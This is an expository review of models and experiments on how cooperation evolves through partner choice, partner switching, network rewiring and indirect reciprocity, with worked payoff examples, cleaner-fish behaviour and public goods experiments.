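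Charging for each new name would discourage cheats, but it would also keep out people who have little to gain from joining. Friedman and Resnick suggest giving each person one permanent pseudonym per community, with encryption to keep it separate from their real name. People could then stay anonymous but couldn't escape their reputations by changing names.

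## Leaving bad partners and changing the network

In Murray and colleagues' network model, an agent that disappoints a neighbour loses only the invitation. The link between them stays, so the agent can win the neighbour back by becoming more trustworthy. In many relationships, however, people leave for good and look for someone else, which takes time and may not get them a better partner.

### Choosy partners

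McNamara, Barta and colleagues (2008), in *The coevolution of choosiness and cooperation*, simulated a population in which each individual inherits two traits, cooperativeness and choosiness. Cooperativeness is how much effort it puts into producing benefits for its partner. Choosiness is the least cooperativeness it will accept from a partner. Neither trait changes during an individual's life, however its partner behaves.

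In Yam's *Choosiness for Cooperation*, individuals play in pairs, and each does best if its partner does most of the work. After every round, they can stay together or "divorce" and draw new partners at random. Changing partners lowers their payoff, so individuals whose partners keep leaving them do badly.

Leaving is worthwhile only if better partners exist and there is enough time to benefit from them. Suppose half of the available partners provide 3 per round and half provide 1, and changing partners reduces an individual's payoff by 4. An individual whose partner provides 1 would gain an average of 1 per round by leaving, so it should leave only if more than four rounds remain. If every partner provides 2, no one should leave.

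These two conditions start a feedback loop. As long as some individuals are more cooperative than others, choosy individuals end up with better partners, so choosiness spreads. Uncooperative individuals then lose their partners more often and are worse off each time they have to find a new one, so cooperativeness spreads too. With more cooperative partners available, individuals can be even choosier. According to the University of Bristol's *Why it pays to be choosy*, cooperation can evolve this way even if the population starts out uncooperative.

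The loop needs a constant supply of variation in cooperativeness. If everyone became equally cooperative, individuals would gain nothing by being choosy, and less cooperative ones could spread again. McNamara and colleagues find that the final level of cooperativeness depends critically on how much variation mutation and similar processes maintain. McNamara and Leimar, in *Variation and the response to variation as a basis for successful cooperation*, warn that modellers often ignore individual differences because they assume these hardly affect the result, when they can change the nature of the game.

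Having to search for a new partner discourages individuals from leaving a bad one, but it also hurts those whose partners leave. In the model in *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, how picky individuals should be depends on how long a search takes compared with how long a partnership lasts. They should be picky if they find partners quickly and keep them for a long time, and accept almost anyone if searches are long and partnerships are short.

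Cooperation can survive even when rejecting partners greatly reduces an individual's chance of playing. In one simulation in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, each rejection of a possible partner halved that chance, but cooperation was still 80%, and 43% of individuals were choosy. When each rejection cut the chance by 90%, cooperation was 72%.

### Leaving without knowing who comes next

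Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo (2014) show in *Leave and let leave* that the freedom to leave can sustain cooperation even if individuals know nothing about their next partner. Each individual in their model either always cooperates or always cheats, and its only other decision is whether to stay after seeing what its partner did. Two cooperators get 3 each and two cheats get 1 each. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. When individuals die, newcomers replace them and tend to copy whoever is doing well.

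The strategy that sustains cooperation is to always cooperate and to leave any partner that cheats. Suppose one in five of the individuals looking for a partner follows it, and the rest are cheats that also leave any partner that cheats. Of 100 new pairs, about 4 will contain two cooperators, 32 will be mixed and 64 will contain two cheats. Every pair with a cheat breaks up after one round. If individuals live for 50 rounds on average, two cooperators stay together for about 25 rounds, until one of them dies.

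At any time there are therefore about 101 pairs of cooperators for every 32 mixed pairs and 64 pairs of cheats. Cooperators spend 86% of their rounds with each other and average 2.6 per round, while cheats average 1.6. Individuals meet at random, but only partnerships between cooperators last, so cooperators end up mostly with each other, which biologists call assortment.

The same arithmetic shows why long lives matter. Let *q* be the share of cooperators among those looking for a partner, and *L* the average number of rounds for which two cooperators stay together. Cooperators then average 3*qL*/(*qL* + 1 − *q*) per round and cheats average 1 + 3*q*. The two are equal when

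3(*L* − 1)*q*² − 2(*L* − 1)*q* + 1 = 0,

which has a solution only if *L* is at least 4. If cooperative pairs are shorter-lived than that, cheats do better whatever the mix. A pair ends when either partner dies, so an average of four rounds together requires an average life of about 7.5 rounds.

This fits the simulations well. Cooperation almost vanished when lives averaged fewer than 8 rounds and settled at a substantial level when they averaged more than 30. With lives of 20 rounds, a population could end up in either state and sometimes moved between them.

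Cheats never disappeared completely. In the cooperative populations, the second most common strategy was to cheat, leave other cheats and stay with any partner that tolerated being cheated. Khodarinova and Webb, in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, also find that cheats and conditional cooperators can coexist stably when players may end their association and live alone.

### Cheats that move on

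The freedom to leave also helps cheats, who can leave before their victims can retaliate. In *Repeated games with partner choice*, Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) study this problem in a model where players can respond to cheating by cheating back, by leaving or in almost any other way. Players learn nothing about a new partner's past.

Suppose cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. Two cooperators then get 2 each per round, and two cheats get 0. If everyone else cooperates from the start of each partnership, a player can earn 3 every round by cheating a partner, leaving, and cheating the next one. So a population that trusts strangers completely is never stable when players can leave.

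Players can protect themselves by not cooperating at first. For example, both partners might cheat in the first round, cooperate from then on, and leave if the other cheats again. Graser and colleagues follow earlier researchers in calling the opening a "trust-building phase", although the trust comes from both partners staying.

To see whether one such round is enough, suppose that each pair also has a 20% chance of breaking up by accident after every round. Pairs of cooperators last five rounds on average and waste the first, so each partner averages 1.6 per round. A constant cheat gets nothing in the first round and 3 in the second, if the pair survives that long, and then its partner leaves. It averages

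0.8 × 3/1.8 ≈ 1.33

per round, which is less than a cooperator earns. But if cooperation gives the partner only 2, cooperators average 0.8 and the cheat 0.89, so players need a second round of trust-building to keep cheats out. This is much like making newcomers to an online community pay their dues, and honest players bear the cost here too.

Leaving is a mild punishment for a lone cheat because it frees the cheat to exploit someone else. If its victims instead stayed and refused to cooperate again, the cheat in the first example would be stuck with each victim until chance separated them, and would average only 0.48 per round. Leaving can hurt cheats more when they are more common, because cooperators stay with each other and cheats looking for a partner mostly find other cheats.

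Leaving is usually better for the victim, too. Graser and colleagues prove that players who leave do better than otherwise identical players who stay and punish, except when cheats are so common that they are already taking over.

In their simulations, the freedom to leave raised average cooperation by 42% and did not reduce it at any combination of settings they tried. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact figure, which depends on the range of benefits they tested.

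Part of the increase comes from assortment, and part from populations escaping universal cheating more quickly. In a population of cheats, a player loses nothing by leaving after each round. If leaving becomes common by chance, a player who stays is easy to recognize. A new type can then spread by cheating once, staying, and cooperating if its partner has also stayed, because it cooperates only with others of its own type.

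Cooperation doesn't last forever in these simulations. When everyone cooperates after the first round, nobody needs to leave, so players who have lost the tendency to leave do just as well as the rest. If players who don't leave become common by chance, cheats can take over.

### Replacing the partner with the worst reputation

Individuals who know something about possible partners can do better than draw one at random. Fu, Hauert and colleagues (2008), in *Reputation-Based Partner Choice Promotes Cooperation in Social Networks*, let individuals on a network cut links to partners with bad reputations and form new ones, which is called rewiring. Feng Fu later used much the same approach with two other mathematicians. In the version that Khoo, Fu and Pauls (2016) describe in *Coevolution of Cooperation and Partner Rewiring Range in Spatial Social Networks*, the model works as follows:

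1. Each individual plays a prisoner's dilemma with all its partners, and either cooperates with all of them or cheats them all. Two cooperators get 1 each, two cheats get *u* each, and a cheat gets 1 + *u* from a cooperator, who gets 0. The number *u* lies between 0 and 1 and measures the temptation to cheat.
2. An individual's reputation is the number of times it has cooperated so far.
3. At each step, one individual, picked at random, may change something. With probability *w* it changes a partner, and otherwise it reconsiders its own conduct.
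4. If it reconsiders its conduct, it compares its total payoff with that of a randomly chosen partner. It copies the partner with probability 1/(1 + e^(*β*(own payoff − partner's payoff))), where *β* sets how strongly payoffs matter. If *β* is 1, it copies a partner that earned 2 more than it did 88% of the time, and one that earned 2 less 12% of the time.
5. If it changes a partner, it drops the one with the lowest reputation that it is free to leave, and links to someone else.

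In the 2008 model, an individual replaces a partner with either the partner's partner who has the best reputation or someone picked at random from the whole population. Fu and colleagues find that cooperation tends to be higher when individuals choose from their partners' partners more often. Cooperation is much lower when individuals switch partners without regard to reputation.

Simply counting past good deeds is a crude measure of reputation, because an individual that cooperated 50 times before it began cheating still outranks one that has cooperated 10 times and never cheated. Fu and colleagues therefore also study discounted reputations.

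Individuals copy partners with high total payoffs, so the number of partners matters as much as it does for agents seeking invitations. If *u* is 0.2, a cheat gets 1.2 from each cooperative partner and a cooperator gets 1. A cooperator therefore earns more if it has over 20% more cooperative partners than the cheat.

Whether cooperators can build up that lead depends on how quickly individuals switch partners. A cheat earns more from each link to a cooperator than the cooperator does, so its victim may copy it before getting a chance to leave. Fu and colleagues find that individuals need to switch more often if the temptation to cheat is higher or the network is denser. Density probably matters because individuals drop only one partner at a time, so a cheat with many partners keeps some of them for longer.

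### Searching further afield

Khoo and colleagues add distance to the model. They place individuals on a grid, usually with fixed links to their nearest neighbours and changeable links to others. Some individuals search for new partners only nearby, which doesn't reduce their payoff, while others search the whole population and lose some payoff each time. An individual that copies a partner's conduct also copies how widely that partner searches.

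If everyone looks for new partners only nearby, rewiring helps cooperators at first, but cooperation declines in the long run. In the main example, nobody can have more than 24 partners, so cooperators can't gain enough partners to stop cheats from spreading. When some or all individuals can search the whole population, cooperators attract partners from all over it and cooperation prevails.

Long-range search also creates roving cheats, which look for partners across the whole population. They take over when switching is slow and the temptation to cheat is high. A cheat's neighbours turn into cheats as well, so it soon has nobody nearby to exploit, and being able to find cooperators elsewhere becomes an advantage. Even where cooperation prevails, roving cheats are often more common than cheats that search locally.

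The model makes roving easier than it might be in real life, because nobody can turn down a new partner. Khoo and colleagues also test a version in which both sides must agree to a link, but individuals accept or refuse based on distance rather than reputation, so a known cheat can still find new victims. If individuals could refuse a cheat because of its record, searching far away would help it much less.

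Better information about reputations doesn't always lead cooperators to search widely. In one set of simulations, long-range cooperators were most common when a search found the best available partner only 15% of the time. When searches succeeded half the time, long-range cooperators drove out the cheats. Cooperators that searched only nearby then replaced the long-range ones, because searching further was wasteful once there were no cheats left.

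Cheats that survive may be confined to the edge of the network. *Enabling Imitation-Based Cooperation in Dynamic Social Networks* (2022) describes a typical outcome of partner switching as a dense core of cooperators surrounded by cheats, who mostly avoid each other and keep links to cooperators in the core.

### Simulated agents that behave like real people

Boero, Bravo and Squazzoni (2010), in *Trust and Partner Selection in Social Networks*, based their agents on the behaviour of real people. They had 108 students play ten rounds of the trust game with changing, anonymous partners. Each student alternated between sending money and deciding how much to return. The researchers then estimated how much each student tended to send, how strongly the last result affected this amount, and, as a measure of trustworthiness, what share of the money in hand the student returned.

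They gave these habits to 104 simulated agents and placed them in different networks. In fixed networks, agents sent and returned about as much as the students had, whatever the shape of the network, and trustworthy agents earned less than others.

In changing networks, an agent could break a link if its partner returned less than the time before. Taken literally, this rule spares a partner that never returns anything. Boero and colleagues tried two ways of replacing broken links. Under one, agents got a new link only if they had none left. Under the other, one of the two former partners, picked at random, started a new link each time. These are the results for agents that began in pairs, with the figures for changing networks taken from the last 10 of 30 rounds:

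| Network | Average sent | Average returned | Correlation of trustworthiness with earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random partner every round | 3.57 | 2.76 | −0.91 |
| Links change, replaced only for isolated agents | 3.68 | 2.96 | −0.66 |
| Links change, every broken link replaced | 4.63 | 5.58 | 0.95 |

When every broken link was replaced, sending money became profitable on average, and trustworthy agents had more links and higher earnings. Many untrustworthy agents ended up isolated. When only isolated agents got new links, being able to leave had little effect, because agents soon had only one or two links each and, without replacements, couldn't keep dropping bad partners.

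Each agent in these simulations returned the same share of its money throughout. Average returns rose through sorting, as trustworthy agents played more of the games, so the simulations don't show that the threat of being left improves anyone's conduct. Real people might also respond to that threat. Experiments summarised in *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* found more cooperation when people could change partners more often.

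The earnings may exaggerate the advantage of trustworthy agents when every broken link was replaced. Each game appears to give both players another 10 units, so an agent with more links would earn more even if nobody sent anything. This also makes the result in the other version puzzling, because trustworthy agents had more links there too but earned less. Boero and colleagues don't explain how both can be true.

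### Copying a neighbour or outbidding a rival

Individuals in the rewiring models copy successful partners, while Murray and colleagues' agents work out their best response. Copying takes much less knowledge, because an individual only has to see how well a partner is doing. But the partner may be doing well for reasons that don't apply to the individual copying it.

In the seven-agent network with rising trust levels, agent 4 earns more than its neighbour agent 6 despite being less trustworthy. Agent 4 owes its high earnings to its position, which agent 6 can't copy. If agent 6 copied agent 4's trust level of 2, agent 4 would stop inviting it and invite agent 5, whose trust level is 2.67. If agent 6 calculated its best response, it would therefore stay above 2.67.

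Calculating agents can also try trust levels that nobody has used before. Agents that only copy can spread existing behaviour, but new behaviour has to come from mutation or chance, as it does in McNamara and colleagues' population.

Competition can go further when trustworthiness comes in degrees. If individuals can only cooperate or cheat, the contest ends once everyone cooperates, because nobody can offer more. Such models can't produce the bidding that took karate club members to a trust level of 30, or the wasteful generosity of competitive helping. They also can't represent an agent that makes small sacrifices but refuses large ones, a pattern that partners may find harder to detect than outright cheating.

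Rewiring would weaken the agent at the centre of a star, since the outer agents could link to each other. But it also turns popular cooperators into hubs, and an agent that chose its conduct deliberately might become less generous once it had many partners. How much less generous it could be without losing them would depend on how quickly they noticed and how easily they could replace it.

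## How partner choice differs from indirect reciprocity

In the models of invitations and rewiring, a good record brings an agent more partners. In theories of indirect reciprocity, it brings help from third parties, as when Carla helps Ann because Ann helped Bob. The two are easy to confuse because reputation matters in both. But Carla gives something up when she helps Ann, whereas an agent that invites a trustworthy neighbour expects to gain from it.

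### Image scoring

The best-known model comes from Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*. Individuals meet in random pairs, with one as the donor. The donor can either refuse to help or give up a payoff of *c* to give the recipient a larger benefit *b*. Everyone starts life with an image score of 0, gains a point each time they help and loses one each time they refuse. Each individual inherits a threshold and helps only recipients whose score is at least that high, so those with a very low threshold help everyone and those with a very high one help nobody.

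In one simulation, 100 individuals had an average of 2.5 interactions each, so recipients had little chance to help their donors in return. Helping lowered the donor's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. Individuals with higher payoffs left more offspring. After 166 generations, the whole population had a threshold of 0, meaning that everyone helped newcomers and anyone who had helped at least as often as they had refused.

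Cooperation rises and falls in cycles if offspring sometimes mutate. When there are no defectors, individuals that help everyone do as well as discriminators, so they can spread by chance. Defectors then exploit them and take over, until discriminators drive the defectors out.

Cooperation also depends on what share of the population knows the scores. When about ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each act, 90% of strategies were cooperative in a population of 20, but only 47% in a population of 50 and 18% in a population of 100.

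Nowak and Sigmund derive a simple condition for this. Let *q* be the chance that a donor knows the recipient's reputation, and suppose that reputation depends only on what the recipient did the last time it was a donor. Donors help anyone they know nothing about. An individual that refuses to help saves *c* and has a bad reputation until its next turn as donor. If donor and recipient turns are equally likely, it can expect to be a recipient once in the meantime, and with probability *q* it then loses *b*. In a population of discriminators, helping therefore pays if *qb* is greater than *c*, or

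*q* > *c*/*b*.

If helping takes 1 from the donor's payoff and adds 3 to the recipient's, indirect reciprocity can sustain cooperation only if donors know the recipient's reputation more than a third of the time. The condition for direct reciprocity is the same, except that it uses the chance of meeting again instead of *q*, the chance that a donor knows the recipient's reputation. The one-third threshold assumes a long game. If *q* is one half, individuals must play more than five rounds on average.

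Agents that discount the future need donors to know their reputations more often. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), agents learn from experience, and both members of a pair can help, so a refusal affects an agent's reputation for only one later interaction. If the agent values a payoff then at γ times a payoff now, the condition becomes γ*q* > *c*/*b*. When *c*/*b* is one third, an agent with a γ of one half would need donors to know its reputation more than two-thirds of the time.

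*Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) finds that incomplete observation has no effect on cooperation, but it studies a different kind of ignorance from the one in Nowak and Sigmund's model. If observers judge only one act in four, a refusal is a quarter as likely to ruin the donor's reputation, but a ruined reputation lasts four times as long, so the two effects cancel out. Donors still know the recipient's reputation, even if it is out of date. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, a donor may know nothing about the recipient, so some defectors get help they wouldn't otherwise receive.

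### The price of refusing a cheat

Under image scoring, a donor who refuses to help a cheat gets a worse score. Suppose Ann must decide whether to help Max, who never helps anyone. Helping lowers the donor's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3. Everyone else helps only people with good scores, and everyone knows everyone's score. By the calculation above, Ann keeps 1 by refusing but loses an average of 3 as a result, so she should help Max.

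Observers look only at what Ann does, so Max's record doesn't affect whether she should help him. She should help everyone if a good score is worth more than the cost of helping, and nobody if it is worth less. Helping only those who deserve it is never better than both, yet cooperation depends on enough individuals doing it. With these numbers, once fewer than a third of the population discriminate, a good score is worth less than the cost of helping, and defectors can take over.

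Mistakes make this worse. If Bob means to help but fails, he gets a bad score. The next discriminator he meets refuses to help him and gets a bad score too, and so on. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later studies found that image scoring can't keep cooperation stable when individuals sometimes make such errors.

### Standing and the leading eight

The economist Robert Sugden had already described a remedy in 1986. Under his idea of standing, a refusal harms a donor's reputation only if the recipient deserved help. Ann can then save 1 by turning Max away, without harming her reputation.

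Observers still need a view on donors who do help someone like Max. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) compares four rules. Under all of them, it is good to help a good recipient and bad to refuse one, but they treat bad recipients differently:

| Rule | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Good |
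| Stern judging | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |

Observers may also consider the donor's reputation. The donor is good or bad, the recipient is good or bad, and the donor helps or refuses, which makes eight situations. A rule labels the donor good or bad in each situation, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa found that only eight of these are stable (recounted in Sigmund, 2015, *The basis of morality*). A population that adopts one of these "leading eight" cooperates, and individuals that always help or always refuse cannot invade it.

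*Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* lists what the eight have in common:

- A good donor who helps a good recipient stays good.
- Any donor who refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- A good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good.
- A bad donor who helps a good recipient becomes good.

The second point covers two situations, one for good donors and one for bad ones, so these requirements fix the label in five of the eight situations. Either label is allowed in the other three, which are a good donor helping a bad recipient, a bad donor helping a bad recipient, and a bad donor refusing to help one. This gives 2³ = 8 rules, including simple standing and stern judging. Scoring and shunning are excluded because they label a good donor bad for refusing to help a bad recipient.

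Observers need to know much more to apply these rules than to apply image scoring. To judge whether Ann was right to refuse Max, Carla must know Max's reputation, which may depend on whom Max refused earlier and what that individual had done before. Sigmund doubts that people normally have this much information or could keep track of it. People may not apply such rules anyway. In *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020) found that people judged a justified refusal to be neither good nor bad.

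### When observers disagree

The leading eight were found in models where everyone shares the same opinion of each individual. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) calls this assumption a strong idealisation but a useful reference point. In models with private judgements, such as the one in *Indirect reciprocity as a dynamics for weak balance* (2025), each observer judges an act by its own opinion of the donor and the recipient, so observers may reach different verdicts even if they apply the same rule.

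*The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains how such disagreements start and spread. Two observers may have seen different acts, or one may have misread an act. Suppose Ann thinks Max is bad, Bob thinks he is good, and they both watch Dana decide whether to help Max.

Under stern judging, Ann disapproves of Dana if she helps Max and approves if she refuses, while Bob does the opposite. Whatever Dana does, they disagree about her too, and will then disagree about whoever deals with her. Under simple standing, they disagree about Dana only if she refuses. Under scoring, they agree about her in both cases, so a mistake about Max doesn't spread to anyone else.

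Stern judging can break down quickly when observers make mistakes. Suppose Ann and Bob see every act and start out in complete agreement, but each accidentally mislabels 2% of acts. They will disagree on about 28% of the population after everyone has acted ten times, and on about 40% after twenty. Disagreement approaches 50%, the level expected by chance. Dana then has nothing to gain by helping, because about half of her audience will think badly of her whatever she does.

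*Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) likewise reports that strict rules such as stern judging fail to sustain cooperation when observers disagree. Observers who use context to excuse justified refusals therefore also have more to disagree about.

Some recent models limit disagreement by having people share their verdicts. In *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback*, one observer in each group judges an act and tells the others, so members of a group always agree. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* instead uses finer scores than "good" and "bad". Someone with a long record of helping can then keep a good reputation after one mistaken observation, which would be enough to turn a simple label from good to bad.

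### Letting donors choose

*Picking strategies in games of cooperation* notes that the standard models pair agents at random. The donor decides only whether to help its assigned recipient. Gilbert Roberts removed this restriction in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (2015) but kept the simple image scores.

Roberts simulated 10,000 individuals, usually in groups of 100. A score is 1 if the individual helped on its last turn as donor, −1 if it refused, and 0 if it has not yet had a turn. Individuals inherit one of four strategies:

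1. Help anyone.
2. Help anyone who has not just refused.
3. Help only those who have just helped.
4. Help nobody.

Helping costs the helper 1 and gives the recipient 2, a much lower ratio of benefit to cost than in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations. Each pair within a group meets only once on average, so direct reciprocity plays almost no part.

In one version, donors get a random recipient. In the other, donors that are willing to help look through their group, one member at a time, until they find someone with a positive score. If they have tried roughly the whole group without success, they must settle for the last individual they met and apply their inherited strategy. These are the average rates of cooperation over 10,000 generations:

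| Reputation rule | Random recipient | Chosen recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 52% | 96% |
| Standing | 85% | 96% |

Choice makes standing almost unnecessary. With random recipients, standing raises cooperation by 32 percentage points, but when donors can choose, it adds almost nothing.

In the earlier example, Ann could deal only with Max, so she had to either spend 1 helping a cheat or refuse and harm her own score. If she can choose her partner, she spends the same 1 on Bob, who has helped others. She keeps her good score, and Max gets nothing. She never has to refuse anyone, so observers don't have to decide whether a refusal was justified.

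Donors discriminated much better when they could choose whom to help. When recipients were picked at random, those who received help had an average score of −0.13, so helpers were no more likely than defectors to receive it. When donors chose, the average was 0.92, close to the maximum of 1, and nearly all the help went to individuals that had just helped someone else.

Roberts found much the same when the population began with nothing but defectors, and when individuals interacted only about twice in their lives. Cooperation was still 95% in groups of 10, but it fell to 71% in groups of 4, where donors have hardly anyone to choose from and defectors periodically take over.

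He also tested an earlier proposal to stabilise image scoring by including individuals that would help but lack the means. Their bad scores give discriminators someone to refuse, so discriminating strategies stay in use. Making 10% of individuals unable to help raised cooperation when recipients were random, but by much less than letting donors choose did. When donors could choose, the same change lowered cooperation from 96% to 81%.

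Partner choice may also make it easier to satisfy Nowak and Sigmund's condition, because a donor that can choose its recipient can pick one whose record it knows, rather than being assigned one at random that it may know nothing about. Roberts therefore argues that individuals do not need to know most of their group. However, an individual might still receive little help if few others have seen its good deeds.

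A weakness of the result is that Ann does no better or worse by being choosy. If she helped whomever she met, she would give up the same 1 and keep the same good score. When Roberts let individuals inherit choosiness separately, only about half of them were choosy, as one would expect if it made little difference to their own success. Defectors then invaded from time to time, and average cooperation fell to 88%. Choosy donors may have survived partly because groups that contained them did better and sent more offspring to other groups.

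### Is the reward help or a partnership?

In what Roberts and colleagues call reputation-based partner choice, the chooser gains because it is choosing someone to work with. They treat this as the main difference from indirect reciprocity. Suppose Ann and Bob each spend 1 on helping someone else, and each hears about the other's good deed. They then choose each other for a joint venture worth 3 to each, so both end up 2 ahead and neither has made a sacrifice to reward the other.

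By this test, Roberts's 2015 model describes indirect reciprocity, despite its title, because donors choose whom to help and get nothing back from them. The 2021 review accepts it as an extension of indirect reciprocity. Murray and colleagues' trust network describes partner choice. A neighbour invites an agent because the neighbour expects to earn more from a game with that agent. The neighbour can also ignore a selfish agent without seeming less trustworthy, since agents judge each other only by the sacrifices they make in games.

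Indirect reciprocity works only if individuals help those who help others and refuse those who don't. Roberts and colleagues argue that it therefore can't explain gifts to charity, because donors can't make their gifts depend on whether the recipients have helped anyone. Under partner choice, a gift may benefit the donor simply by showing others that the donor is generous or can afford it, even if the gift does no one else any good. The review mentions people who contribute to a shared project even when their contribution doesn't affect the outcome, apparently because they want to be seen contributing.

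The amount of help differs too. Nowak and Sigmund let some individuals stop helping once their own score was high enough. When everyone knew all the scores, the most common strategy of this kind stopped helping at a score of 1, because a higher score brought no extra help. When only some individuals saw each act, individuals benefited from continuing until they reached 4. In both cases, a certain score was good enough. An agent that competes for invitations has to beat its rivals, so the reputation it needs rises whenever they improve.

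Not everyone accepts the separation. The biologist Richard Alexander, who introduced the term "indirect reciprocity", used it much more broadly. In one of his examples, as Sigmund describes it, A helps B, C sees this and later helps A, and A then helps C in return. C has used A's treatment of B to find a reliable partner. Alexander described people as constantly judging who they would benefit from dealing with in future, which is close to a definition of partner choice. In another passage, quoted in *Reciprocity and Reputation*, he says that a person's access to resources depends partly on what others think of them.

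Some later researchers also use the term "indirect reciprocity" broadly. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* discusses buyers' attention to sellers' reputations as part of it. In *Indirect Reciprocity with Optional Interactions and Private Information*, Olejarz, Ghang and Nowak (2015) study players who agree to play with anyone they don't know to be a defector. Each time a defector exploits a cooperator, it loses some of its social ties, so it has fewer potential victims. Olejarz and colleagues call this indirect reciprocity, but a player who turns down a known defector is protecting itself, as someone choosing a partner would.

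Roberts and colleagues say that others have wrongly used "indirect reciprocity" for every benefit that comes through third parties. This is doubtful as history, because Alexander's broad meaning came first. But the broad meaning covers two situations with quite different problems. Observers need a rule for judging which refusals are justified if refusing spares the donor a sacrifice and so looks selfish, but not if everyone can see that a person would naturally avoid a bad deal.

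| | Indirect reciprocity | Partner choice |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays to discriminate? | The donor, if refusing a cheat harms its own reputation | Usually nobody, apart from the cost of searching; the chooser expects to gain |
| What must observers know? | What the donor did and, under standing or stern judging, the recipient's reputation | How good a partner someone is likely to be |
| What is the reward? | Help, at a cost to the giver | Access to a partnership that benefits both sides |
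| Are moral rules needed? | Yes, to separate justified from unjustified refusals | No |
| What does the network do? | Spreads news and affects whether observers agree | Spreads news and limits who can choose whom |

Disagreement also does less harm under partner choice. If Ann distrusts Max and Bob trusts him, Ann works with someone else and Bob works with Max. One of them may be wrong, but Bob has no reason to think less of Ann for avoiding Max.

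Networks affect both mechanisms through the news they carry. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* notes that people are unlikely to pass on bad news about someone to that person's friends, so people in different parts of a network may hold different opinions of the same individual. In a close-knit circle, people can check what they hear with others who know the person concerned, which helps observers agree, as indirect reciprocity requires. But a circle with few outside links also has few alternative partners, which weakens partner choice.

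Roberts and colleagues think partner choice explains more of everyday life than indirect reciprocity does. They argue that in a large society where people come and go, people who will never meet again are unlikely to know each other's reputations. Online ratings are an exception, since they show buyers how sellers they have never met have behaved. But a buyer who picks a highly rated seller wants a good deal and isn't making a sacrifice to reward the seller, so this is also partner choice.

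### The cleaner fish and its audience

Proponents of partner choice and of indirect reciprocity both cite the cleaner fish as an example of their mechanism. Cleaners can cheat their clients by biting them, but they behave better when a client waiting its turn can watch how they treat another fish.

Sigmund lists a 2006 study of cleaner fish, by Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter, among the few documented cases of indirect reciprocity in nonhuman species. Roberts cited it in 2015 as evidence of image scoring. But the 2021 review by Roberts and colleagues, including Bshary, treated the behaviour of cleaner fish as partner choice.

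On the indirect reciprocity interpretation, the cleaner gives up a tasty bite, which benefits the first client, and the second client rewards the cleaner with a meal of parasites. A third party returns the favour, as in Alexander's examples.

But the second client gives up nothing. Suppose an honest cleaning is worth 3 to a client and one with bites is worth 1. The client gets 2 more by going to a cleaner it has seen behave well than by going to a biter. If it sees the cleaner bite and swims away, it has only avoided poor service. Other fish don't have to judge whether it was right to leave, so the cleaner can lose customers for biting without any rule about justified refusals.

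Observing clients with no parasites would help distinguish partner choice from indirect reciprocity. If clients choose cleaners only for the service, a client without parasites should not visit even the most honest cleaner. If clients reward cleaners for treating others well, it might still give that cleaner something.

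## What experiments with people show

In experiments with people, researchers can separate partner choice from other reasons for helping, because they control who learns about a generous act and who can choose whom afterwards. Many experiments use a public goods game, in which each member of a group decides how much of their money to put into a shared pot. The researchers then increase the pot and divide it equally among all members, including those who put in nothing. The group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, but each member earns more by holding back, and contributions usually fall towards the end of the game.

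### Do people give more when they may be chosen?

Barclay (2004), in *Trustworthiness and competitive altruism can also solve the "tragedy of the commons"*, had 120 people play this game in groups of four. Each player received 10 lab dollars in each of five rounds, and Barclay multiplied the pot by 1.6. A player who contributed a dollar therefore got only 40 cents of it back, while the other three got 40 cents each. Players used pseudonyms, and a blackboard showed how much each had contributed.

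Each player then had another 30 lab dollars to send in the trust game, where money again tripled on its way to the recipient. The groups differed in what they knew about this game while they were filling the pot:

- Ten groups knew only that another game would follow.
- Ten groups knew that each player would deal with all three others and could send up to 10 lab dollars to each.
- Ten groups knew that each player would choose a single partner and could send that partner all 30.

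When players had to choose a single partner, someone whom all the others chose could receive 90 lab dollars before tripling, compared with at most 30 when everyone dealt with everyone.

Contributions tended to fall when players didn't know about the trust game and rose slightly when they did. Having to compete for a single place made no difference until the last round, when contributions fell by $3.20 per group if players would deal with everyone and rose by $1.28 per group if they had to be chosen.

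Barclay presents this as the first experimental evidence that people compete to be the most generous. The evidence is fairly thin, since it comes from one round and two sets of ten groups. The stakes were also small. A lab dollar was worth about nine Canadian cents on average, so the difference in the last round was roughly ten cents per player. People might compete harder for a business partner or a spouse, but they would also have to give up more to do it.

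The design may have weakened competition too. Each player could trust only one other, which Barclay notes may have left little reason to be the second or third most attractive partner. Players who thought they couldn't come first might have given up, like the agents in the karate club that dropped to zero after losing every tie.

People may also be more generous simply because someone is watching. Barclay and Willer (2007), in *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*, separated this effect from that of the chance of being chosen. According to *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*, two people could each donate up to $10, and the researchers doubled the donations. One of the two then played another game with a newcomer. Some newcomers got a partner at random, and only some of these knew what that partner had given. Other newcomers knew what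 both people had given and chose between them. Barclay and Willer found that people competed to be more generous when they could benefit from being chosen, and that newcomers chose the most generous people more often.

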